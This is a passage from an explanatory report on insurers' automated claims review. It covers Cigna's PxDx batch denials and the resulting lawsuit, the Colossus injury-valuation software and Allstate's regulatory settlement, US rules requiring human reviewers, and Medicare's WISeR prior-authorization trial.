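The case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, shows why the list matters as well as the review time. A blood test in 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Reading the file did not correct the mistake on appeal because the second doctor applied much the same rule as the software.

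Few patients would appeal over a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent would appeal a PxDx denial.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete". State insurance commissioners and members of Congress then raised concerns, according to Becker's, and the company gave a fuller answer that summer. Cigna (2023) described PxDx in a July press release as a simple way to pay doctors faster. Its longer statement, Cigna's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, makes these points:

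- The software sorts claims by matching codes and involves no algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that Cigna pays for only with certain diagnoses, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests.
- It runs after treatment, when the doctor sends the bill, so it cannot stop a patient from getting care.
- Cigna pays 94 percent of these claims automatically, and PxDx denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims.
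- Most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, because a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for it.
- Medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor, who can appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

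The percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months, and even a small share of claims can be more than physicians can read. If those denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million. If they were just under 1 percent of all claims, Cigna handled a little over 30 million, which is plausible for a company with 18 million people in its plans.

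Cigna's other points are weaker. PxDx checks a code against a list and sorts the claim accordingly, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right that it isn't artificial intelligence. An employer that pays its workers' medical bills itself does keep the savings, but Cigna also sells insurance, and Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had improved the company's own bottom line. ProPublica reported that Medicare automatically rejects wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna disagrees, saying Medicare denies claims whose diagnosis does not fit its coverage guidelines.

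Cigna defended the review as adequate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case. It wrote that medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they can do this efficiently because the policies already reflect peer-reviewed research. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another one.

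There is a reasonable argument for signing denials in batches. If a plan covers a chemical peel only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists a different one, the rest of the file may add nothing. Experts made the medical judgment when they wrote the policy, and making a physician repeat it 100,000 times would be an expensive formality. Muney similarly said that individual reviews would require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine.

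But this is an argument that a physician does not need to decide each case, which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's claim that a physician does. Muney said no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims, which contradicts the company's description in court. Neither statement was made under oath. Cigna's advice to resubmit a claim with a new code also suggests that the code determines the result, since the software will then pay the claim without a physician's involvement.

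### A queue does the work of a target

A Cigna medical director signing PxDx denials would not get as far as disagreeing with the software, because nothing in a batch of mismatched codes shows which claim deserves a second look. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. A naviHealth coordinator could at least study a case and conclude that the patient needed another week, even if she worried about how the extra days would affect her adherence target.

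The director who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed about 10,000 hours to spend five minutes on each, but two months of full-time work is only about 320 hours. At that volume, physicians have too little time to review claims and override denials, even if no manager forbids it. Cigna's monthly spreadsheet tracks how many cases physicians handle, which could discourage careful reading even without any mention of whether they agree with the algorithm. ProPublica did not report that Cigna disciplined anyone for being slow.

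An investigator should therefore look for different evidence at each company. At naviHealth, the important evidence is in management records. At Cigna, the number of denials and the hours worked would show whether individual review was possible. It would also help to know what share of mismatched claims medical directors decided to pay, but Cigna's public statements do not include that figure and ProPublica could not establish it.

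### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, and the case had six plaintiffs by the time the court considered whether to dismiss it. The plaintiffs alleged that their employers' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. They said PxDx made those decisions instead and the physicians only rubber-stamped them.

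Cigna (2024) argued in its motion to dismiss that PxDx only identified claims the company had a right to deny. It also pointed out that the complaint described doctors using the system. Cigna said that if doctors issued the denials, a medical director had made each decision, as the plans required.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts often defer to a plan administrator's interpretation of its own documents, and he assumed for the sake of argument that he should do so here. He held that even with this deference, Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that conflicts with the plan's plain language. He therefore let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim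 that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

He applied the same reasoning to a California statute that lets only licensed physicians or other competent health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. The statute predates the state's 2024 law on software in coverage reviews. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, physicians who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. This claim also survived, because ERISA displaces many state laws but does not displace those that regulate insurance. The patients suing UnitedHealth lost similar state claims because the Medicare Act's exception for state laws is much narrower.

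The ruling is the clearest judicial statement so far on whether a physician's signature is enough, but Judge Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true. These included the 1.2-second figure, which the plaintiffs took from ProPublica and Cigna disputes. The judge also did not say how much review a medical director must do. Cigna says its physicians read the codes and the policy for each claim, which is more than pushing a button but less than examining a patient's file, and the ruling does not settle whether that is enough. It would help the patients suing UnitedHealth only if they could show that physicians there also signed denials without real review, which the company's sworn declarations contradict.

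The judge resolved only one factual question, and he sided with Cigna. Julie Kessel, a physician at the company, swore that PxDx had not processed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so those three could not challenge the system.

Judge Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had identified a plan term that entitled them to payment. They chose not to amend their complaint. They could therefore win an order changing how Cigna reviews claims without proving that it should have paid for a particular test.

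In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services "are medically necessary". The plaintiffs say the plans reserve that decision for a medical director.

Two plaintiffs remain. Abdulhussein Abbas left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which does not give a reason. Samantha Dababneh is challenging the denial of a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch is challenging the denial of injections for a pinched nerve. Rentsch sued too late to bring a claim under the California statute, so that claim now depends on Dababneh.

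According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by late August, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The lawyers are sharing the work of gathering evidence with a similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*. Both sides proposed that Cigna respond to the plaintiffs' class certification request by January 11, 2027, and an earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The filings through August contain no ruling on whether Cigna broke its promise.

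### Is the physician a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied who gets blamed when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system. John Naughton's column on Memex lists people in this position, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as another example. Software flies the plane for most of a trip, but US regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout.

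Much of this fits Cigna's medical directors. They sign denials based on a list, and they have no time to question it as they work through the queue. The only name on the decision van Terheyden received was that of a physician who had probably never considered his case. ProPublica later published the names and denial totals of three directors. The executives who chose which tests to add to the list had the real control, and a former official said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

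The comparison partly fails because a pilot or safety driver may have only seconds to take over from a machine that has behaved unexpectedly, while Cigna's physicians faced no emergency and the system was working as its designers intended. The physicians could see how quickly they were signing, month after month, and each had a medical license and the authority to refuse. A director who refused might only have passed the queue to a colleague, but that is a weak excuse for signing 121,000 statements of medical judgment without making the judgments. These physicians are more like minor participants than accidental scapegoats, and they bear a real but limited share of the responsibility.

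The patients sued the Cigna companies and none of the physicians. Cigna cites the physicians' involvement as proof that the process was proper. It does not accuse them of making mistakes, so their signatures protect the company in a different way from the one Elish describes. Under Judge Drozd's reading of the plans, Cigna would lose that protection if the plaintiffs prove their account of how the physicians worked.

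## Colossus: an earlier dispute over software that valued injury claims

Years before patients sued UnitedHealth and Cigna, car insurers faced a similar dispute over Colossus, a program that estimated the value of injury claims. Insurers described it as one of several tools for claims adjusters, the employees who investigate claims and negotiate settlements. Critics said insurers used it to lower payments generally. The dispute produced two kinds of evidence that nobody yet has for naviHealth. After a trial, a judge made findings on how often staff departed from the software's figure, and state regulators examined how an insurer ran its tool.

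### From an injury to a dollar range

Colossus dates from 1988, when an Australian government insurer that was losing money sought a computer system to reduce its claims payments. This history comes from *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top expert on the software but wrote as a critic. By 2003, the vendor stated on its website that 13 of the 20 largest US property and casualty insurers used Colossus, according to Insurance Journal's *Wash. Woman Files Bad Faith Lawsuit Against Farmers Ins* (2003).

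Allstate's 2010 agreement with state regulators, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), describes how the program worked:

1. The adjuster enters details of the injury, treatment and prognosis from the medical records.
2. The software compares them with about 600 injury profiles and applies about 10,000 rules to assign "trauma severity points".
3. A curve converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which are mainly compensation for pain and suffering.
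4. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and the injured person's share of the blame, and the software adjusts the total.

The bottom of the range was usually 20 percent below the top. The medical rules came with the software, but each insurer decided how many dollars the points were worth in each region. Allstate had 119 regions and reviewed their curves every 12 to 18 months, a process called tuning.

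### How tuning moved every offer

Tuning is supposed to keep the software's figures in line with recent settlements. But if an insurer lowers the curve by 20 percent, every range the software produces falls by 20 percent, even though the injuries and the adjusters are the same. According to an internal Allstate memo quoted by Romano and Hunter, the company had tuned Colossus about 20 percent below its regional averages. The memo became public through *Hensley*, a class action filed in Arkansas in 2005. Other documents from that case show that the vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), advertised average savings of 19.8 percent.

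Some of Allstate's earlier settlements may have been too generous, so paying less did not necessarily mean underpaying. The company redesigned its claims process in the 1990s because its injury payments were rising faster than both inflation and other insurers' payments.

Insurers check the curve with a "payment rate", which is the total they paid divided by the total Colossus recommended. Suppose an insurer has been paying about $10,000 for a certain injury and then sets the top of the range at $8,000. If adjusters keep paying $10,000, the payment rate is 1.25, and the next tuning should raise the curve. If managers hold them to $8,000, the rate is 1.00 and the curve appears to be correct. Tuning therefore corrects a low curve only if adjusters are free to pay more than Colossus recommends.

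The result also depends on which settlements are in the sample. Under the procedure Allstate adopted in 2010, staff review any payment at least 50 percent above or below Colossus's high figure and may remove it if factors outside the software significantly influenced it. This keeps unusual cases from distorting the average, but it can also keep an adjuster's largest overrides from ever affecting the curve.

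Insurers and CSC defended Colossus mainly for its consistency. Ed Charlton, a CSC vice president, told the trade publication CLM that the software could make evaluations more consistent and less subjective. That is a real benefit, because there is no bill for pain, and two adjusters may value the same injury very differently. Regulators expected such systems to be "just one factor" in a settlement, according to Financial Advisor's *Federation Charges Insurance Companies With Underpaying Claimants*.

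A curve 20 percent too low is just as consistent as an accurate one. In a 2005 internal email, someone at CSC doubted that clients had spent millions of dollars on Colossus only to be consistent.

### Approval rules, averages and pay

The same Allstate memo told managers to run reports comparing each adjuster's average settlement with the low and high Colossus figures. It allowed adjusters to pay above the Colossus range if the amount was within their authority, but predicted that most would want to settle within or below the range. naviHealth's reported targets also applied to averages rather than individual cases.

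Notes by Westfield Insurance employees, also from *Hensley*, describe how strictly other insurers applied Colossus. Ohio Casualty used what insurers called the "hammer" approach, requiring adjusters to use Colossus on eligible claims and stay within its range. A representative also said the company tied pay to Colossus goals. Motorist Mutual let staff exceed the range with a supervisor's approval, while St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. These notes are secondhand, but they suggest that the same program could be advisory at one insurer and close to binding at another.

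Adjusters also learned which answers would make the software produce the figure they wanted. Insurance Services Office, which sold a competing product, told potential customers that savings from Colossus usually shrank as a result, from about 20 percent to between 1 and 7 percent. The company said its own product recorded every attempt and could alert a supervisor when someone kept trying for a higher number. This was a sales pitch, but it points to a problem with measuring how often adjusters agree with the software. When a settlement falls within the recommended range, the adjuster may have chosen the figure first and then got the software to recommend it.

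### Farmers in court

The best evidence of how often adjusters departed from Colossus comes from a lawsuit about overtime. Federal law exempts some administrative employees from overtime pay if their work requires discretion and independent judgment. Farmers therefore had a reason to emphasize its adjusters' judgment, and the adjusters had a reason to play it down.

After a three-week trial in *In Re Farmers Ins. Exchange Claims Representatives Overtime Pay Litigation*, Judge Robert Jones (2003) found that injury adjusters used Colossus in about 70 percent of claims. Farmers considered it mandatory wherever it applied. About 30 percent of the claims valued with Colossus settled above its range and 13 percent below, which leaves about 57 percent within it.

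More than two in five settlements fell outside the range, which is far from de facto automation. Adjusters had to document their reasons for going above or below it, but needed a supervisor's approval only to go above. Farmers also had a policy of "zero tolerance" for overpayment and audited closed files to look for it, so the pressure favored lower settlements. Even so, adjusters went above the range more than twice as often as below it, so they could evidently do so despite the approval rule.

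Jones called the software "a waste of time and money" and found that it had undervalued claims in courtroom demonstrations. He concluded that injury adjusters exercised considerable judgment and were not entitled to overtime, although he ruled for some other groups. The override figures come from his original findings, but the appeals court relied on his amended findings in *In re Farmers Insurance Exchange Claims Representatives' Overtime Pay Litigation* (Jones, 2004).

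The Ninth Circuit ruled for Farmers on all the adjusters' federal claims. In *Miller v Farmers Insurance*, Judge Barry Silverman (2006) reasoned for the court that estimating software no more eliminates judgment than reference books or expert opinions do. But the overtime test applies to the whole job. An adjuster who investigates a crash, decides who was at fault and negotiates with a lawyer exercises judgment even if a manager dictates the figure for pain and suffering. The court therefore did not decide whether Colossus controlled that figure.

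Other suits made more serious allegations. Barbara Martin, a Washington woman with lasting back and neck injuries, had a policy that would pay up to $100,000 if the other driver's insurance fell short. In her 2003 complaint, she alleged that Farmers offered nothing under the policy because of an artificially low Colossus valuation, and that the company tied employees' pay to low settlements. An arbitrator had valued her family's losses at $377,000, and Farmers then paid the policy limit. The award shows that the earlier offer was much too low, but not that Colossus was the reason. In Oklahoma, a longtime Farmers adjuster alleged that the company fired her for objecting to the program, according to Courthouse News.

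### What state examiners could obtain

A claimant sees only the offer. Even if they learn that Colossus produced it, they cannot tell whether the insurer lowered the curve the year before, or whether people in the next state get more for the same injury. A state regulator can find out through a market conduct examination, an inspection of how an insurer treats its customers, because it can demand the insurer's records. It also controls the insurer's license.

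That leverage mattered with Allstate, which had paid fines for refusing to turn over records. The company published internal documents about its claims process in 2008, after Florida threatened to stop it from selling new car policies there. In March 2009, Illinois opened an examination of Allstate for itself and Florida, Iowa and New York. It was the first multistate examination of a national insurer to focus on claims software. Steve Nachman, a New York insurance official, told Hemenway (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators".

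The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours and reviewed over a million pages, including claims manuals, training materials and documents about how Allstate tested and tuned Colossus, along with records from *Hensley*. Allstate supplied data on nearly two million injury claims. The examiners also interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees in four states and questioned the company about how it evaluated and paid its adjusters. A single claimant would have had little chance of gathering all this, although *Hensley* shows that a large class action can also force insurers to produce internal records.

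The plan included a third phase, in which examiners would read individual claim files, but the four lead regulators decided it was unnecessary. So they never checked whether adjusters had entered injuries correctly, which tuning records cannot show. If an adjuster enters a herniated disc as a soft-tissue injury, Colossus will give a low figure that looks normal for the injury recorded. Romano and Hunter criticized the examination for leaving out data entry and noted that the examiners never interviewed Romano. They recommended that future examiners compare files with the data entered, obtain performance reviews, and require insurers to keep every version of a Colossus report. With those versions, an examiner could see whether a supervisor had told an adjuster to change the inputs.

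### What the examination found

The lead regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They also found no evidence that Allstate required adjusters to settle within a range of Colossus's value. They criticized Allstate's management because the company had not consistently followed its criteria for choosing the settlements used to tune the software and lacked a uniform method for deciding how many to use. The New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010) said the company had failed to tune the software consistently across regions.

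In the interview with CLM, Nachman said that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning and that some had omitted important data such as jury verdicts. The agreement reports no evidence of impropriety in any particular tuning decision. Both can be true if the managers were careless rather than dishonest, but leaving out large jury awards could lower Colossus's valuations whatever the managers intended.

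According to the agreement, Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90 percent of those within an "Evaluation Range". After the adjuster investigates, an experienced employee called an Evaluation Consultant reviews the file and agrees a range with the adjuster, using Colossus's figure as one input. The 90 percent figure therefore shows that adjusters followed the consultants. Colossus's own influence depended on how often the consultants changed its figure, which the agreement does not report, even though Allstate had provided data on nearly two million claims.

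The regulators' finding on underpayment is also limited. They said they had not reviewed individual files and therefore made no finding about the payment of any particular claim. Their conclusion is evidence against an obvious, company-wide scheme, but it does not show that Allstate paid injured people the right amounts.

### What Allstate paid and agreed to change

Allstate set aside $10 million for the 45 states that signed, mainly to train examiners to monitor claims software. The four lead states each received $50,000 of that for their expenses. According to Hemenway, states that could not reserve their share for training would put it into their insurance department's general fund. Allstate neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. None of the $10 million went to injured people, but Romano and Hunter report that class members in *Hensley* received more than $400 million. Those payments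 also came from settlements, not findings that the insurers had underpaid.

The agreement also required Allstate to change how it handled claims. The table lists the main changes and their likely effect on an adjuster's freedom to depart from Colossus.

| What Allstate agreed to do | Effect on adjusters |
|---|---|
| Tell claimants that it may use Colossus | Little; claimants learn about the program but do not receive its report on their injury |
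| Follow a written tuning procedure with head-office review | Limits managers' control of the figures but does not give adjusters more freedom |
| Audit tuning, data entry and the consultants' reviews | Checks compliance with procedures but does not require a count of overrides |
| Have no rule requiring settlements based "solely" on Colossus | Still allows a rule that adjusters need approval to exceed its range |
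| Offer no incentives to settle above or below its value | Removes a reward for underpaying but, read literally, allows one for matching the software |

New York's press release describes the last term as barring Allstate from rewarding settlements "at or near" the Colossus value. That would rule out an adherence target, but the wording Allstate signed would not. The agreement also covers only adjusters and Evaluation Consultants. Romano and Hunter pointed out that many of these employees' superiors could earn bonuses, and that Romano's salary at Allstate had depended partly on the size of claims payments.

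The settlement mainly changed Allstate's documentation and its control over tuning. Better tuning could help claimants by raising offers in a region where managers had set the curve too low. But under the agreement, Colossus still produced a figure, a consultant set a range, and the adjuster negotiated within it. The new notice to claimants described Colossus as "only one factor among many", which was its formal role. The agreement provided for annual reviews through 2015, but only to check whether Allstate was following these terms, so the company could have passed every review even if its consultants had adopted the Colossus figure in every case.

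## US rules that require a person to decide

The regulators who settled with Allstate tightened the company's control over Colossus but left open how strictly managers could hold adjusters to the software's figures. Health insurance regulators have since focused on the person who signs off on a denial. Federal and state rules adopted since 2023 let insurers use software in coverage reviews but require a qualified person to make or review that decision.

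naviHealth's reported 1 percent adherence target is a useful test of these rules. A rule might have prohibited the target, made the company disclose it, or given an inspector a way to detect it. The documents describing the target date from before most of the rules took effect, so the question is whether a company could run the same target today.

### The Medicare Advantage rule

CMS issued the main federal rule in April 2023, and it has applied since January 2024. A February 2024 memo to insurers, CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), explains what insurers must do:

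- They must decide medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.
- They must apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Where those are incomplete, insurers may write their own, but have to publish them online, free of charge, with the evidence behind them.
- A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.
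- A utilization management committee, led by the plan's medical director, must review the policies for prior authorization and similar controls every year.

The memo also allows an insurer to use software like nH Predict to predict a length of stay, but the insurer may not end coverage because of the prediction "alone". It must re-assess the patient before issuing the notice, and it may stop paying only if the patient no longer needs that level of care. If the patient appeals, the insurer must prove its decision was correct.

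The word "alone" still allows denials that rest partly on a prediction. In Frances Walter's case, the medical director also asserted that she had recovered. The duty to re-assess her would have protected her better, because her medical notes showed that she had not recovered.

An insurer could meet all these requirements and still hold its coordinators to a 1 percent target. The rule governs the physician's decision to end a stay, but not the coordinator's reasons for referring the case instead of approving more days herself.

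CMS has one promising argument against such a target. The memo bars predictive software from applying coverage criteria that the insurer has not published. If a target leads staff to end stays on the predicted date, that date is in effect an unpublished criterion. But patients' files would not mention the target, so CMS would have to infer it from a pattern, such as coverage ending on the predicted date far more often than patients' recoveries could explain.

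The utilization management committee is unlikely to find the target either, because it reviews policies, and a coordinator's performance goals are in personnel documents, which a contractor may keep.

CMS planned to audit insurers covering about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members in 2024. Physicians would reread denied requests, and auditors would check the reviewers' expertise and the committee's membership. Rereading files can catch a bad denial regardless of its cause, but the memo's list of audit topics does not include how insurers evaluate or pay their reviewers. CMS can respond to violations with warnings, corrective action plans, fines, or limits on marketing and enrollment.

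WHA (2024), Wisconsin's hospital association, reported that the American Hospital Association had told CMS early on that some plans intended to carry on as before despite the rule. The inspector general's audit covered requests from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. Its reversal rate suggests that requiring a qualified reviewer had not made the original denials much easier to defend.

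CMS strengthened the rule in 2025 by confirming that patients can appeal decisions made during a stay. The Trump administration did not finalize a 2024 proposal to address bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

### California's SB 1120

California went further in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of the bill, begins with the risk that AI trained on biased data will make human bias appear neutral. Most of the law's clauses therefore regulate the software. The table lists the relevant clauses from the text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024).

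| Clause | Requirement | Effect on an adherence target |
|---|---|---|
| (k)(1)(A) and (B) | The tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, and not rely "solely" on group data | None; this concerns how the tool reaches its output |
| (k)(1)(D) | The tool must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking" | The best ground for a ban |
| (k)(1)(G) | State regulators may inspect the tool | Little, unless they also ask for personnel records |
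| (k)(1)(H) | Written policies must describe the tool's use and oversight | Could force disclosure if a target counts as part of its use |
| (k)(1)(I) | The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes | Could detect a target if the review covers how staff use the output |
| (k)(1)(K) | The tool must not directly or indirectly harm the patient | Could apply, but someone must show that the target cost a patient care |
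| (k)(2) | The tool may not deny, delay or modify care; a licensed professional must decide | None if a licensed physician reviews the case and signs |

nH Predict might well satisfy the clauses on data. It compares patients with a large group, but it selects the comparison group using answers about the individual patient, and UnitedHealth could argue that the estimate is therefore not based "solely" on group data.

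The ban on supplanting providers' decisions is more promising. A tool can supplant a nurse's judgment without issuing a denial if her managers discipline her for departing from its output. An insurer would reply that the managers, not the software, supplanted her judgment, and that a physician still made the decision. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) does not settle the point, because it repeats the ban without defining "supplant" and gives much more attention to discrimination.

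SB 1120 requires the professional to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the individual circumstances. California already required a licensed professional to make these denials when Cigna's medical directors were signing them in batches. Nobody could do the review SB 1120 describes for 50 claims in ten seconds, so the added wording would make a similar practice harder to defend.

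The same section of the code also bars the insurer from cutting off care during a stay until the treating provider has been told of the decision and has agreed on a care plan. That gives the nursing home's doctor some power over the outcome, whatever targets the insurer's staff have to meet. The insurer must also give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. This identifies the physician but not a manager who set a target.

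State regulators must check compliance during their regular surveys of health plans and can fine a plan for each failure. But the law doesn't cover most of the patients in this dispute, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. According to KFF, federal law also generally exempts employers' self-insured plans from state insurance rules, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

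### Other states and the insurance commissioners

Many other states have copied parts of California's approach, but some rely on different methods. KFF's comparison, which covers laws enacted by late April 2026, includes these three:

- Illinois controls who decides. Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer may not rely solely on an automated process.
- Utah requires disclosure. Organizations that use AI in coverage reviews must tell the public, the state insurance department, their network providers and each member.
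- Texas relies on inspection. Its insurance commissioner may examine a reviewing company's use of an automated decision system at any time.

An Illinois insurer could adopt a 1 percent target and still have a clinical peer sign every denial. Under Utah's law, patients would learn that a tool exists, which Medicare's notices do not include, but they would not learn that a nurse's job might depend on agreeing with it. A Texas inspector could uncover the target, but only by asking for performance goals as well as technical documents.

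The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance and creates few new duties. It states that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing law and that insurers should adopt written policies and controls. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a system, how staff use it and what results it produces.

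The commissioners have also developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires about an insurer's use of AI, its governance, its high-risk models and the data behind them. The governance questions could lead an examiner to staff targets, but only if the examiner thought to ask how managers measure the people who use a model. In 2009, examiners did question Allstate about how it evaluated and paid adjusters.

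This kind of supervision will matter more as the tools spread. KFF cites an NAIC survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states, in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning for some task.

### The federal effort to override state rules

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with a national standard. Its 2026 policy framework calls for overriding "cumbersome" state laws while preserving states' power to enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. A December 2025 executive order had created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and an earlier plan recommended withholding some federal funding from states with burdensome rules. Congressional Republicans tried and failed in 2025 to ban state AI regulation for ten years.

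KFF warns that an override could nullify state protections in coverage reviews, although its reach is uncertain. A clause that applies only to AI tools looks more vulnerable than an ordinary insurance rule about who may deny care. A state could also ban adherence targets without mentioning AI, by prohibiting insurers from rewarding or disciplining reviewers for how closely their decisions match any predicted length of stay. Such a law would be harder to describe as AI regulation, and it would also cover targets that came from a spreadsheet.

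### WISeR: pressure from a payment formula

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial of it, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests using AI and human clinicians. If a doctor does not ask for approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

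The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse something. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) and the later CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describe the calculation for a refused request:

1. CMS takes Medicare's average spending on the service in that region.
2. It deducts a discount for refusals that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. If they used to deny 3 percent of claims, the discount is 3 percent.
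3. It pays the company a percentage of the remainder. The American Hospital Association put this share at 10 to 20 percent, according to HFMA, an association of health care finance professionals.
4. It adjusts the payment for the company's accuracy and timeliness.

On a $1,000 service with a 3 percent discount and a 15 percent company share, the company earns $145.50 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

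CMS pays the company only once for a refused request, however many times the doctor resubmits it, and the company pays for each new review. The company gets nothing if it later approves the request, and CMS takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. These terms discourage refusals that doctors are likely to fight, but the company still earns money from a wrong refusal if the doctor and patient give up.

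The quality adjustment is supposed to deal with that problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial and obtained a guide showing that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example above, a company earns $145,500 for 1,000 correct refusals. If it adds 200 wrong refusals that nobody reverses, and its total payment is cut by the full 10 percent, it earns about $157,000. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the company adds fewer than about 111 wrong refusals. This calculation leaves out the cost of extra reviews and CMS's power to withhold payment or expel a company, which may be stronger deterrents.

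CMS's own actuary warned that the vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter, which opposes the trial, puts the vendors' share as high as 25 percent.

An appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician. CMS also audits the companies' decisions. The safeguards CMS has published do not cover the clinicians' caseloads, pay or performance goals. A company that wants more refusals could therefore set its staff targets based on the payment formula, and the required signature would not show that it had.

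Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, describes its technology as "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Federal and company officials estimated that 62 percent of Texas requests were approved on the first try. The company's description can be true even though the other 38 percent were not, because the software selects which requests go to a reviewer.

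### What WISeR has produced so far

The trial began badly. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request because its software was not ready. One request elsewhere in the program went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within 72 hours. In the first three months, two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, refused more than it approved.

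Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, had been getting a spinal injection every three months for years. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he drove to Oklahoma City in February, learned that he now needed approval, and spent ten hours on the road before he got the injection. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS center in charge of the WISeR trial, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

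CMS has required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that the findings concerned timeliness, not the accuracy of the company's AI. Patients need prompt answers, but penalizing slow reviews without checking how carefully clinicians do them could make clinicians more tempted to accept whatever the software suggests.

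The first independent measurement of the trial's effects appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Relative to the trend elsewhere, steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care that patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. Refusals may explain only part of the drop, since some doctors may have stopped offering the services or may still have been waiting for an answer.

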